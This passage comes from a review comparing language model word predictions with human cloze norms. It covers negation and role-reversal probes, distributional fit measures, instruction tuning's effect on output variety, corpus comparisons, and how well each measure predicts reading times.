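*Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* expanded ROLE-88 and the simple category statements to about 1,500 sentences each. The researchers had GPT-3 write sentence pairs, discarded most of its output by hand, and kept 750 role-reversal pairs and 750 negation pairs. They also made 770 negation pairs from a template.

Larger sets make it easier to detect real differences between models. A study would have a 26 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the two best models with ROLE-88, and a 72 per cent chance with the enlarged version, ROLE-1500. But size isn't always enough. For the negation pairs made from a template, the chance was only 4 per cent because the two best models performed almost equally well.

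The share of contexts in which the target verb was among the top five predictions fell on the enlarged role-reversal set, from 37.5 to 21.5 per cent for BERT-large and from 55.7 to 26.1 per cent for RoBERTa-large. GPT-3 scored only 24.6 per cent on sentences it had generated.

People also did badly on ROLE-1500. Two annotators each completed 100 of the sentences, and only 10 per cent of their answers matched the targets. Their agreement was .07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The target was the verb GPT-3 had written, but such contexts usually allow many verbs. In a ROLE-88 sentence about a librarian who "documented which journalist the celebrities had ____", for example, the target is *avoided*. A person who wrote *hired* or *met* would be marked wrong without having confused the roles. Low accuracy on ROLE-1500 is therefore weak evidence of a problem with roles. The results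 also don't show whether models prefer a verb in the context it fits, because the researchers didn't calculate that score for this set.

Some of the changes in results between the old and new sets probably come from the scoring. The largest GPT-2 got 0 per cent on the original affirmative category statements and 63.6 per cent on the template version. A difference in ability seems unlikely to explain that jump, because both versions use the same kind of sentence.

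For negation, the researchers defined sensitivity as the percentage of pairs in which adding *not* changed the model's first choice. BERT-large scored 33.3 per cent on the original set, 53.5 on the template version and 40.3 on the GPT-3 version. They took such results as a sign that the small test had underestimated BERT. But a changed answer can still be wrong. In Ettinger's results, BERT-large's first choice was *bird* after "A robin is a" and *robin* after "A robin is not a". That pair counts as sensitive, although the second answer is false.

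### Negation in current models

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, used a stricter version of this measure. They inserted *not* or a similar expression into questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and counted how often a model that had answered the original correctly changed its answer. A model fails if it answers "Madrid" both times and passes if it changes to "Paris", which is also another city rather than an unrelated word.

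The eight models repeated their original answers in 37.4 to 71.1 per cent of cases, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at 52.0 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 39.7 per cent. Larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family repeated themselves less. Higher confidence in the original answer made a model more likely to repeat it. When models changed their answers, the new ones nearly always belonged to the right category.

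These failures are much more recent than BERT's, but the question "What is not the capital of Spain?" is as strange as the sentence "A robin is not a ____". A person might reasonably suspect a typo and answer "Madrid". Human answers to the same questions would show how much of the failure rate is due to the wording.

A wrong answer also doesn't show that a model lacks information about the negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that parts of openly available models processed negation correctly, while attention in later layers promoted simple shortcuts. Disabling those attention components greatly improved accuracy. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), models' accuracy also differed dramatically depending on whether the same negation was expressed with *not* or a prefix.

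Yoon and colleagues attribute the failures to a difference between models and people: models suppress the original answer and promote a favoured alternative, whereas people first retrieve the original meaning and use it to work out what to exclude. For the claim about people, they cite experiments by Fischler and by Nieuwland and Kuperberg. Fischler's results support that order of processing, but Nieuwland and Kuperberg argue against it because their readers took account of natural negation immediately. The contrast between people and models is therefore less certain than Yoon and colleagues suggest.

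### When cloze norms are useful

Cloze norms are most useful for inferences that lead people to a particular word, as in the lipstick item. They can also work for inferences with several good answers, such as those in ROLE-88, if researchers compare the same word across contexts and report how often people gave it in the context it fits. Without that frequency, a reader can't tell whether a gap of .233 reflects confusion about roles or a wide choice of verbs.

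When an inference only rules a word out, people's completions are weak evidence of whether they made it, so truth or plausibility judgements are better for "A robin is not a ____". But context can make the completion of a negated sentence predictable. Suppose a text describes children who are confused because whales live in the sea and have fins, then continues, "Their teacher explained that a whale is not a ____". Most people would probably write *fish*. Researchers could also norm the version without *not*, where *mammal* is the likely answer, and use the difference in the cloze probability of *fish* as a human baseline for negation.

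## Large-scale comparisons of human and model completions

Ettinger's tests measure a model's responses to a few words that experimenters chose. Researchers can also compare models with people on every answer to a sentence, using the 3,085 English sentences from Peelle and colleagues' norms. Jacobs and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with GPT-2, RoBERTa and several sizes of Pythia, and concluded that models can't replace the cloze task. Jacobs and Grobol used the same sentences in 2026 to test seven sizes of Pythia. The larger models matched people's answers better, but even the best match was moderate.

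All of these are small base models. The largest has 2.8 billion parameters, and none was trained to follow instructions, so the results don't describe current chatbots.

### Five models and a bee sentence

The table shows the five most common human answers to "He hated bees and feared encountering a ____" and the five most probable tokens from each model.

| People | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-2.8B |
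|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *hive* | *bee* | *swarm* | *lot* | *swarm* | *swarm* |
| *swarm* | *swarm* | *bee* | *swarm* | *bee* | *bee* |
| *bee* | *hive* | *hive* | *bee* | *new* | *h* |
| *nest* | *black* | *sting* | *new* | *pest* | *was* |
| *wasp* | *bad* | *spider* | *threat* | *h* | *colony* |

Every model has *swarm* and *bee* among its top three completions, but none ranks *hive* first, although 43 per cent of people wrote it. *Lot* makes sense only if the sentence continues, as in "a lot of them". The models also differ because of their vocabularies, since those of GPT-2 and RoBERTa include *hive* as a whole word, while Pythia seems to split it.

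Across all the sentences, Pythia-160M's first choice matched people's most common answer only 28 per cent of the time. Not every mismatch is a clear failure, because Peelle and colleagues deliberately wrote many stems without an obvious ending, and for those the most common answer may be only slightly more common than the next.

Jacobs and colleagues also examined the model's lower-ranked predictions. Their counts correspond to 40 predictions for each sentence, or 123,400 in total, of which 17,147 matched a human answer, fewer than six per sentence. People gave another 39,995 answers that weren't among the model's predictions, so the predictions covered about 30 per cent of people's distinct answers. Some of the unmatched predictions were probably good completions that none of the 100 people happened to write, and others were fragments.

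### How well the probabilities match

For each human answer, Jacobs and Grobol compared the cloze probability with the model's probability for the answer's first token. The best model was a Pythia-2.8B trained on deduplicated text. Its probabilities had a correlation of .49 with the human ones, so a linear fit would account for about a quarter of the variation in the human probabilities. Jacobs and Grobol consider the test sentences unlikely to have been in Pythia's training text, so memorisation probably didn't inflate the result.

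The model's probabilities were about right on average for words that almost nobody wrote and for words that everybody wrote, but too low for words in between. For example, the words with a cloze probability of .75 received a model probability of only about .25.

Jacobs and Grobol checked whether this depended on the scale. Most answers have very low probabilities, so a few popular ones can dominate an ordinary correlation. Log-odds reduce this problem by stretching out both ends of the scale:

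$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of .75 means odds of 3 to 1, or log-odds of 1.10, while a probability of .25 has log-odds of −1.10. On the log-odds scale, model and human values were again clearly related, with a regression slope of 0.244. Rescaling the model's probabilities over only the answers people gave raised the slope to just 0.252. The model still gave most answers too little probability, although it may have given the most popular ones slightly too much. Jacobs and Grobol also cite the regression's negative intercept as evidence that the model's probabilities were too low, but they don't make clear whether the regression predicts the model's log-odds or people's, and the intercept's meaning depends on which it predicts.

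The correlation between ranks was similar, at .48, and the model tended to rank people's popular answers too low. Even a perfect model wouldn't reach 1, because the order of words that only one or two people wrote is largely chance. Neither study reports how well half the participants' answers predict the other half's, so we don't know how far .48 is from the highest achievable value.

These correlations also depend on the material. Hao, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing*, compared model surprisal with cloze surprisal for each word of 16 newspaper sentences. The correlation was .63 for GPT-2 and .58 for a 5-gram model, which predicts a word by counting what followed the previous four words in a large body of text. On the Peelle sentences, a 5-gram model's correlation with people was only .18. Running text has many small words that can be predicted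 from the few words before them, whereas the missing word in the Peelle sentences is the last one, which usually depends on the whole sentence.

### Similar answers from different computations

In one part of their 2026 paper, Buxó-Lugo and colleagues examined layer by layer how GPT-2, RoBERTa and Pythia-160M arrive at their predictions for the Peelle sentences. A language model processes text through a series of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into word probabilities. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the same conversion to earlier layers to show what the model would predict if it stopped there.

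The models' agreement with people generally rose from layer to layer and was highest at the last layer, where Pythia had the best rank correlation, .452. The probabilities of people's answers rose gradually in Pythia but changed sharply at the last layer in GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

Another example is a passage about Easter Island's ecosystem, which "was suffering from the effects of ____". At an early layer, Pythia's top predictions were mostly strings of brackets and other symbols, while GPT-2's were common words such as *the* and *a*. RoBERTa's last layer predicted *deforestation*, *pollution* and *erosion*. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that a similar fit to human data doesn't mean that two models compute their predictions in the same way, let alone that either works like a person.

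The final probabilities from Pythia and GPT-2 had a correlation of .92, far higher than either model's correlation with people. Random error in the human data explains some of this difference, but the difference also means that agreement between two models is poor evidence that people would agree with them.

All three models matched people less well on rarer answers, perhaps partly because cloze norms have low resolution. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, estimate that it would take many millions of participants to measure how much more predictable *banana* is than *cassowary* after "I purchased a ____".

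### Word sequences and meaning

Jacobs and Grobol asked why larger models fit people's answers better. Small models may rely more on common word sequences. Consistent with this, rank correlations with a 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia fell from .57 for Pythia-70M to .44 for Pythia-2.8B. Removing repeated passages from the training text also made the models less like the 5-gram model and more like people. People's answers were only weakly related to 5-gram scores and almost unrelated to overall word frequency.

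The evidence that larger models' answers are closer to people's in meaning is weaker. Jacobs and Grobol represented each answer as a vector, a list of numbers that places words used in similar ways near each other. They found each word's 20 nearest neighbours, once among people's answers and once among the model's, and divided the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on at least one. For *bee*, the five nearest words in the human data were *moth*, *mosquito*, *spider*, *bug* and *bird*. Pythia-2.8B had the same words except for *insect* in place of *bird*, so the two lists share four of six distinct words, an overlap of 67 per cent.

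With 20 neighbours, the average overlap was 48.7 per cent for Pythia-70M and 49.8 per cent for Pythia-2.8B, which means that about 13 of the 20 neighbours were the same. The increase was statistically significant but tiny for a model with 40 times as many parameters. It is hard to tell whether 49 per cent is high or low, because there is no figure for the overlap between two groups of people. All the vectors also came from Pythia-2.8B, so some overlap would appear even if people and models used the words in quite different sentences.

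Jacobs and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about meaning. They sorted answers into clusters and found that clusters built from the model's answers described people's answers poorly. But they had first set aside the answers that people and the model shared, which exaggerates the difference.

Grouping answers by meaning can still be useful. Jacobs and Grobol (2025), in *Towards a Bayesian hierarchical model of lexical processing*, clustered the answers in the Provo Corpus, which has about 40 human guesses for nearly every word in 55 short passages. They then added up the cloze probabilities within each cluster. People read a word faster if its cluster had a higher probability, even when the word's own cloze probability was zero. However, the clusters partly reflect parts of speech, and the largest contains 1,534 words, so they are much looser than groups of synonyms.

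### Comparing whole words

The studies of the Peelle sentences score only the first token of each answer. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, avoided this by having models generate text after each Provo context and keeping the first complete word. They repeated this 40 times per context for most models and 1,000 times for GPT-2, then compared the proportions with people's using total variation distance:

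$$\text{TVD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{w}\left|p(w \mid c) - q(w \mid c)\right|$$

This is the share of probability that would have to move between words to make the two distributions identical. It is 0 if they match and 1 if they have no words in common.

| Compared with people's answers | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Other people | .42 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | .61 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | .64 |
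| GPT-2, trained further on Provo passages | .66 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), asked 40 separate times | .76 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), asked once for 40 options | .82 |

The human figure of .42 comes from splitting each context's participants into two groups of about 20. It is well above zero largely because small groups differ by chance, so it is a fairly lenient target. BLOOM has more than 1,000 times as many parameters as this version of GPT-2, but its distributions are only slightly closer to the human ones. Ilia and Aziz estimate that they would have to replace about 60 per cent of GPT-2's distributions with human ones to bring its distances to the human level.

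GPT-2 did best when the context left little choice, such as when a verb needed a particular preposition, and worst when people's answers varied widely. Grouping words with similar meanings didn't change the overall pattern, so synonyms such as *couch* and *sofa* don't fully explain the mismatch between people and the model.

### Is the shortfall the model's fault?

The shortfall on popular answers arises partly because models also assign probability to fragments and to words that nobody wrote. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the shortfall persisted when Jacobs and Grobol rescaled the probabilities.

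First-token scoring overstates the model's probability for *hive*, because it counts all the probability of the first token, *h*. Scoring the whole word would lower that probability and make the shortfall larger.

Another part of the shortfall may come from sorting words by their cloze probability. Suppose a model assigns a probability of .25 to one word in each of four sentences, and the shares of people who write those words are .75, .10, .10 and .05. The shares average .25, so the model is right on average. But a researcher who looks only at the .75 word will find that the model's probability is .50 too low.

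Any imprecise forecast produces this pattern. If a model's probabilities were right on average at every level and had a correlation of .49 with people's, a straight-line estimate is that it would give words with a cloze probability of .75 only about .22, close to the .25 that Jacobs and Grobol observed. (The slope is .49 squared, or .24, and the average cloze probability is about .055, because people gave about 18 different answers per sentence.) This calculation is rough because the real relationship isn't a straight line. Sorting the words by the model's probability instead would help show whether the model spreads its probability too evenly across words or is just poor at predicting which word people will prefer.

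People's answers may also exaggerate their expectations if the strongest candidate usually wins the race that Staub and colleagues describe. Suppose someone gives one word a weight of .25 and fifteen others .05 each. If the chance of writing a word were proportional to the square of its weight, the person would write the first word 62.5 per cent of the time. A model that matched the person's expectations perfectly would give that word a probability of only 25 per cent, and would therefore seem to greatly underestimate it.

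Jacobs and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 and RoBERTa match human responses less closely than Pythia does partly because they were trained more heavily on web text.

A mismatch with cloze data also doesn't mean that a model is bad at the task it was trained for. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, found that people were consistently worse than GPT-2-large at predicting the next token of web text. In the Provo passages, the smallest GPT-2's confidence in its first choice differed by only .02 on average from how often that choice was the actual next word. Ilia and Aziz warn that this measure doesn't indicate how well a model reproduces human variation. GPT-2's confidence can closely match its accuracy on the text even when its predictions are far from people's answers.

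Ranking errors are harder to dismiss. A model that ranks *swarm* well above *hive* is wrong about which word people prefer, even if *swarm* is a reasonable prediction for written text. That may not matter to someone who wants to predict text, but it is a failure in a model meant to substitute for human participants, whatever the cause.

### Temperature and training on human answers

Researchers have tried to bring models closer to people by adjusting their temperature, a setting that makes the distribution sharper or flatter. At temperature $T$, a word's probability becomes

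$$p_T(w \mid c) = \frac{p(w \mid c)^{1/T}}{\sum_{v} p(v \mid c)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results, as in the example of the person whose favourite word rises from .25 to .625. When Ilia and Aziz used this setting with GPT-2, its distance from people fell only from .64 to .61. This sharpening might help more on the Peelle sentences, many of which have a strong favourite. But it can't correct the order of the answers, because if *swarm* is more probable than *hive* at one temperature, it is more probable at every other.

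Raising the temperature should make a model's answers more varied, but it doesn't guarantee human-like variety. Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 1.5, well above the default of 1, and it still completed the country club sentence with *exclusive* nearly every time.

A more direct approach is to train a model on people's answers. Eisape, Zaslavsky and Levy (2020), in *Cloze Distillation*, did this with an LSTM, an older type of neural network. For each Provo context, training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

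$$L = \alpha D + (1-\alpha)S$$

$D$ is the divergence between the human and model distributions, and $S$ is the model's surprisal for the actual next word. (One equation in the paper has a minus sign, which would reward high surprisal, but the paper's diagram shows a plus.) The model trains only on the text when $\alpha$ is 0 and only on people's answers when $\alpha$ is 1.

Each passage was held out in turn for testing. The LSTM's average divergence fell from 3.8 with human answers alone ($\alpha = 0$) to 3.6 with a mixture ($\alpha = .65$). This improvement is small compared with the differences between models, since GPT-2 had a divergence of 2.30 without any training on cloze data. However, the LSTM had fewer than 2,700 cloze contexts to learn from, compared with about 100 million samples in its earlier training.

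In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) had more success with newer models. They trained GPT-2 and an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B on most of the Provo passages and tested them on the rest.

| Training | GPT-2, distance from people | Mistral-7B, distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| None | .607 | .812 |
| The passages' actual next words | .612 | .805 |
| Most common human answer | .556 | .563 |
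| All human answers | .550 | .499 |
| Other people, for comparison | .443 | .443 |

Training on the passages themselves made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the human answers rather than familiarity with this kind of text. Training on all the answers closed about 85 per cent of the gap between Mistral's distance and the human figure, but only about 35 per cent of the gap for GPT-2. Mistral needed only a couple of thousand contexts to achieve this, which suggests that it already had much of the relevant information but wasn't using it to vary its answers.

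The training made Mistral worse at factual questions with only one right answer, but it moderately improved GPT-2, which had been poor at them. A model trained to reproduce the spread of human answers may also spread its answers when only one is right.

### What instruction training does to variety

Before this extra training, the instruction-trained Mistral's completions were much further from people's than those of the far smaller GPT-2. In Ilia and Aziz's study, ChatGPT's completions were further from people's than those of either base model. These comparisons involve different models, so they can't show that instruction training caused the difference.

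Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared base models with the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They told each model to choose at random according to stated probabilities, such as 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, and ran each request 200 times. They did not use cloze data. The table shows the average distance between the models' choices and the requested probabilities across five tasks.

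| Model | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .19 | .34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | .20 | .45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .20 | .54 |

OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from each training stage, got worse at every stage. Its distance rose from .236 as a base model to .321 after training on example answers, .411 after training on preferences between answers, and .442 after reinforcement learning. Extra training alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because a version of Qwen that was trained on much more text, mostly for coding, did slightly better than the original base model.

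Instruction training also narrows models' predictions for ordinary text, though by very different amounts. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) compares base and chat versions of Llama on text written by people. Average entropy per word fell from 1.862 to 1.174 for Llama 3 8B, but only from 1.854 to 1.731 for Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction training can therefore make a model's answers much less varied, but how much depends on how developers do it.

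Models may retain information about variety after this training. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make one random choice at a time, the average distance between its choices and the target distribution was .52, compared with .03 when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single answer. That task is easy because the prompt states the target, but describing the distribution had a similar advantage on 100 opinion survey questions where the prompt didn't state it. The distance from the real survey results was .46 when they asked GPT-4o to answer as 100 different people and .22 when they asked for the percentages directly.

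The same approach might work for cloze norms. A researcher could ask a model what percentage of people would write *hive*, *swarm* or *nest*, instead of asking it to complete the bee sentence 100 times. In the closest test so far, Ilia and Aziz found that ChatGPT did worse when they asked for 40 options at once than when they asked 40 times. That result is discouraging, but asking for percentages would be a fairer test, because asking for 40 options encourages the model to give 40 different words, while 40 people often repeat one another.

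## Cloze responses compared with corpora, response times, reading times and brain responses

When a model's predictions differ from cloze norms, either could be wrong about what people expect. People's answers in a cloze task may differ from the expectations they form as they read. Nobody can measure these expectations directly, so researchers compare cloze probabilities with other evidence. They count the words that follow the same contexts in written text, time people's answers, and record how long people take to read a word and how their brains respond to it.

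### People's answers and written text

Smith and Levy (2011), in *Cloze but no cigar*, took 300 four-word sentence openings from a trillion words of English web text. The openings were common enough that Smith and Levy could count which words came next. They asked students to type a natural continuation of each opening. After excluding six who admitted to using Google, they had 134 students. They also compared the answers with about 89 billion words from American books. The table shows some of the largest differences.

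| Opening | Next word | Share in the corpus (%) | Share of people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the winter and ____ | *spring* | 66 | 40 |
| | *early* | 13 | 0 |
| | *summer* | 4.2 | 32 |
| | *fall* | 2.3 | 19 |
| After a cup of ____ | *coffee* | 39.6 | 28 |
| | *tea* | 39.1 | 61 |
| The time needed to ____ | *complete* | 41 | 6.7 |
| | *finish* | 0.3 | 10 |
| It usually takes the ____ | *form* | 34 | 1.5 |
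| | *cake* | 0 | 8.3 |

People usually say "fall and winter", so *fall* rarely comes after "winter and" in ordinary text. Nearly a fifth of the students wrote it anyway, probably because *winter* made them think of other seasons. On a logarithmic scale, cloze probability correlated at .52 with the web figures and .59 with the book figures. These correlations leave out words such as *early* and *cake*, which appeared in only one of the two sources.

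Smith and Levy then modelled how people's answers differ from text. With $p_{\text{text}}$ as a word's share in the corpus and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ as properties of the word, such as its familiarity,

$$p_{\text{cloze}}(w \mid c) \propto p_{\text{text}}(w \mid c)^{\alpha} \times e^{\beta_1 x_1(w) + \beta_2 x_2(w) + \cdots}$$

If people's answers matched the corpus, $\alpha$ would be 1 and every $\beta$ would be 0. An $\alpha$ above 1 would mean that people concentrate more on the most likely word than the corpus does, and an $\alpha$ below 1 that they spread their answers more widely. The estimate of $\alpha$ was .79 for both corpora. By itself, this would turn shares of 90 and 10 per cent into about 85 and 15 per cent, the same effect as running a language model at a temperature of about 1.27. The flattening was stronger in more constraining contexts.

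This counts against the idea that everyone reports a favourite word, which would produce an exponent above 1. It also seems to conflict with the Pythia results, in which the model gave people's popular answers too little probability. But two measures that agree only moderately can produce both patterns, depending on which one a researcher starts from. Smith and Levy started from words common in text, while Jacobs and Grobol started from words people favoured. Some of the flattening may therefore come from the imperfect match between the corpus and the language the students knew.

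The exponent explains only part of the winter example. In the corpus, *spring* is about 16 times as common as *summer*. An exponent of .79 would reduce that ratio to about 9, but among the students it was only 1.25, so other preferences must matter too. Smith and Levy found that people favoured words that are familiar, concrete and common across many contexts.

People also favoured words that they associate with other words in the opening. To measure this, Smith and Levy used data from free association, in which people see a single word and give the first word it brings to mind. If $a_i$ is the share of people who respond to the $i$-th word of the opening with the word in question, its overall chance of coming to mind is

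$$1 - \prod_i (1 - a_i)$$

For example, if two words in an opening evoke *fall* in 20 and 10 per cent of people, the combined value is 1 − .8 × .9 = .28. Words with higher values appeared in people's answers more often than their frequency in text would predict. Such associations may make *football* a more popular answer in the touchdown item.

### Where the distortions arise

People's cloze answers could differ from corpus text for three reasons. The corpus may be a poor sample of the language people encounter. People may have learned inaccurate expectations from that language. Or their expectations may be accurate, but the cloze task may distort their answers, for instance because long words take more effort to type.

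If the cloze task distorts people's responses, cloze probability would be an unreliable control for predictability in experiments. Suppose people avoid typing long words. Readers would then expect a long word more than a short word with the same cloze probability. A researcher who matched the two words on cloze probability could mistake this difference in predictability for an effect of length.

Smith and Levy ran a reading experiment with 38 students to narrow down the source. They chose 179 of the openings, gave each one two possible fifth words and completed the sentences. Each student read one version of each sentence, pressing a key to reveal each word. Smith and Levy measured the reading time for the fifth word and the one after it, because a difficult word often slows reading of the next.

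Smith and Levy found that cloze probability predicted reading time after they controlled for corpus probability, whichever corpus they used, but corpus probability predicted nothing further once they controlled for cloze. If the cloze task were the only source of distortion, counts from text should have predicted reading times better than cloze probabilities did, because they would be closer to readers' real expectations.

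People might read familiar words faster however predictable they are. Because people also favour familiar words in their cloze answers, this could explain why cloze predicted reading times better than the corpora did. Smith and Levy therefore added familiarity and the other word properties to the analysis. Cloze remained a significant predictor in the comparison with web text but not in the comparison with books, where they had usable data for fewer sentences.

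The experiment suggests that readers share at least some of the biases in cloze answers, so the task can't have created all of them. It doesn't show whether readers have inaccurate expectations or accurate expectations about a kind of English that the web and books represent poorly. Smith and Levy also accept that the task may still cause many of the differences.

### A race between candidate words

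Smith and Levy's comparison assumes that if the task adds no distortion, each answer is a random sample from the person's own probabilities. Response times can be used to test this. Staub and colleagues showed people unfinished sentences and measured how long they took to start saying a continuation. People gave popular answers faster than unpopular ones. They also gave answers of equal cloze probability faster when the context was more constraining.

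Nakamura (2023), in *Generating and Measuring Predictions in Language Processing*, explains that random sampling doesn't predict slower responses for rarer words, because drawing a rare word from a set of probabilities should take no longer than drawing a common one. The slower responses are also hard to explain if each person thinks of only one word, since someone whose only idea is *smuggler* should say it as quickly as someone else says *thief*.

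Staub and colleagues propose a race between candidate words, which can explain these response times. In Nakamura's example, "The cop arrested the ____", *thief* might finish in 400 milliseconds, *suspect* in 800 and *smuggler* in 1,200, so the person answers *thief*. These times vary from one occasion to the next. If *thief* took 700 milliseconds and *suspect* took 600, the same person would answer *suspect*.

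Words that gain activation quickly win more often and finish sooner, so popular answers are fast. The race also explains the effect of constraint. In a constraining context, an unpopular word has a very fast competitor and wins only when it is unusually fast itself, whereas a slow word can still win when all the candidates are slow.

On this account, a cloze probability is the proportion of races that a word wins, and nobody needs to have that number in mind. Response times add information about how strongly the context activated the word. A language model's probabilities have no direct equivalent of these times, because the model computes them for all possible next tokens together.

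Later studies found similar patterns. *Case Clozed*, a study of young children's predictions, describes a 2023 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which adults gave high-cloze answers faster and also responded faster in high-constraint contexts. *Faster Speech Slows Predictive Processing* (2026) reports a Mandarin experiment in which people started responding after about 880 milliseconds in high-cloze contexts and about 1,090 in low-cloze ones.

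The original race model predicts the direction of these effects but not their size. Nakamura found that people's response times fall more steeply with cloze probability than the model's do, because people produce slow words more often than it predicts. Making the model's finishing times more variable corrects this, but then its response times vary too much. Nakamura's simulations matched people better when active words also slowed their competitors, a process called lateral inhibition.

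Nair, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for the contribution of semantic factors to speeded cloze production times*, also question whether the candidates race independently. They grouped the answers from Staub's experiment by meaning, for example putting *book* and *movie* together as answers to "The internet review trashed the ____". People gave an answer faster if its group was popular, but slightly more slowly if participants had also given other answers from the same group. Related words seem to both help and hinder one another, so a word's cloze probability may depend on its competitors' meanings as well as on how well it fits.

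### Cloze probability and reading time

Researchers also disagree about how reading time changes with predictability. On a linear account, a drop in a word's probability from .9 to .8 matters as much as a drop from .2 to .1. According to surprisal theory, every halving of the probability adds the same amount of reading time. Differences between very small probabilities therefore matter a great deal in surprisal theory, but cloze norms can't measure them. As *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* points out, the theory predicts the same effect for a drop from .99 to .01 as for one from .0099 to .0001.

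In *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) placed each of 216 words in three contexts that made it very, moderately or hardly predictable. For instance, *glasses* is very predictable after "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear" but not after "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear". They measured how long 216 people took to read the word and the two words after it. In a second experiment, 36 students listened to a context and then named a picture of the missing word.

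| Mean cloze probability | Reading time, three words (ms) | Picture-naming time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| about .91 | 933 | 424 |
| .20 | 953 | 597 |
| .01 | 957 | 644 |

If the relationship is linear, a drop in cloze probability from .91 to .20 (a difference of .71) should slow people down 3.7 times as much as a drop from .20 to .01 (a difference of .19). The observed ratios were 5 for reading and 3.7 for picture naming. Surprisal theory predicts that the second drop will have nearly twice the effect of the first. Combined data from eight earlier eye-tracking experiments also favoured a linear relationship.

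Brothers and Kuperberg recognised that 90 cloze responses per context can't distinguish a probability of 1 per cent from one of .0001 per cent. To check whether this had hidden an effect, they added estimates from a trigram model, which uses only the two previous words, and an LSTM neural network. Neither improved the predictions of reading time, but both were poor substitutes for people. The trigram model gave an average probability of only 2.1 per cent to the words that 91 per cent of people had written.

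The same reading data can support different theories of reading, depending on whether researchers measure predictability with people or with a model. Nair and Oh report that when Shain and colleagues replaced the cloze probabilities with GPT-2's, the same reading times supported surprisal theory. Nair and Oh also cite an eye-movement replication by Buggy and colleagues (2026) that found a logarithmic relationship between predictability and reading time.

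### Why GPT-2 predicts reading times better than cloze does

Nair and Oh asked which measure predicts reading times better, and why. They used the smallest GPT-2 model and three collections of English text with both cloze responses and reading times.

| Text | Cloze responses per gap | Reading measures |
|---|---|---|
| Brothers and Kuperberg's 216 words, each in three contexts | about 90 | Self-paced |
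| Provo Corpus, 55 short passages | about 40 | First-pass, go-past |
| UCL corpus, sentences from online novels | about 80 | Self-paced, first-pass, go-past |

In self-paced reading, people press a key to see each word. The other measures come from eye-tracking. First-pass time runs from when the eyes first land on a word until they leave it. Go-past time continues until the eyes move beyond the word to the right, so it includes any time spent rereading earlier text.

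For each of six reading-time measures, Nair and Oh used a statistical model to predict reading time from basic properties such as the word's length and frequency. They then added cloze surprisal, GPT-2 surprisal or both, and tested the predictions on held-out data. On all four eye-tracking measures, adding GPT-2 surprisal to a model with cloze surprisal improved predictions, but adding cloze surprisal to a model with GPT-2 surprisal did not improve them significantly. On the two self-paced measures, both kinds of surprisal predicted reading times poorly and neither had a significant advantage.

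They then altered GPT-2's probabilities in three ways to find out where its advantage came from. Removing a feature of the probabilities that contributes to the advantage should make the predictions worse.

The first alteration replaced GPT-2's exact probabilities with counts from as many samples as there were human answers, so that the two measures had the same resolution. With 40 responses and the study's correction for zeros, a word that nobody gives has a probability of 1/240, or a surprisal of 7.9 bits. A word that all 40 people give has a surprisal of about 2.5 bits, so the scale covers little more than 5 bits.

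The second alteration removed distinctions between similar words. Nair and Oh divided GPT-2's vocabulary into clusters and gave each word the total probability of its cluster. If *couch* and *sofa* were in the same cluster, for example, they would get the same probability. The third alteration prevented GPT-2 from predicting rare words. In the main analysis, only tokens that occur at least about ten times per million words kept their probabilities, and all others received the same very small value.

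Each alteration significantly weakened GPT-2's predictions of reading time. The effect was clearest for the Provo passages, where cloze now explained differences in reading time that the altered GPT-2 could not. The UCL sentences contain only common words, so removing rare words made little difference there.

The result for resolution matters most for comparing people with models. With the same number of responses, GPT-2 no longer predicted reading times better than people did. Much of its original advantage came from comparing its exact probabilities with human estimates based on 40 to 90 answers, so that advantage doesn't show that GPT-2 predicted the next word better than the people in the cloze task.

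Nair and Oh suggest that cloze might predict reading better with more responses. This is plausible, but their experiment made GPT-2 less precise instead of making cloze more precise. A large cloze study would test the idea directly. More responses should help most with uncommon words.

The evidence about similar words is harder to interpret. In the main analysis, Nair and Oh divided about 50,000 tokens into 80 clusters, an average of more than 600 per cluster. One cluster contained *leg*, *heart* and *tongue*, which readers clearly don't expect equally in the same context. Even the finest version had only 1,000 clusters, or about 50 tokens each. Grouping such different words together would make any predictor worse, so the result doesn't show that readers distinguish close synonyms such as *couch* and *sofa*.

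Nair and Oh also tried counting similar answers towards a word's predictability, so that *sofa* would count as more predictable if many people had written *couch*. This method predicted reading times poorly, whether the answers came from people or GPT-2. Counting only exact matches in the same answers worked better.

### Predicting the N400

*So Cloze yet so Far* (Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen, 2021) compares cloze surprisal with surprisal from eight language models, using N400 brain responses previously recorded from 334 people at nine British laboratories. The cloze probabilities came from 30 people per sentence.

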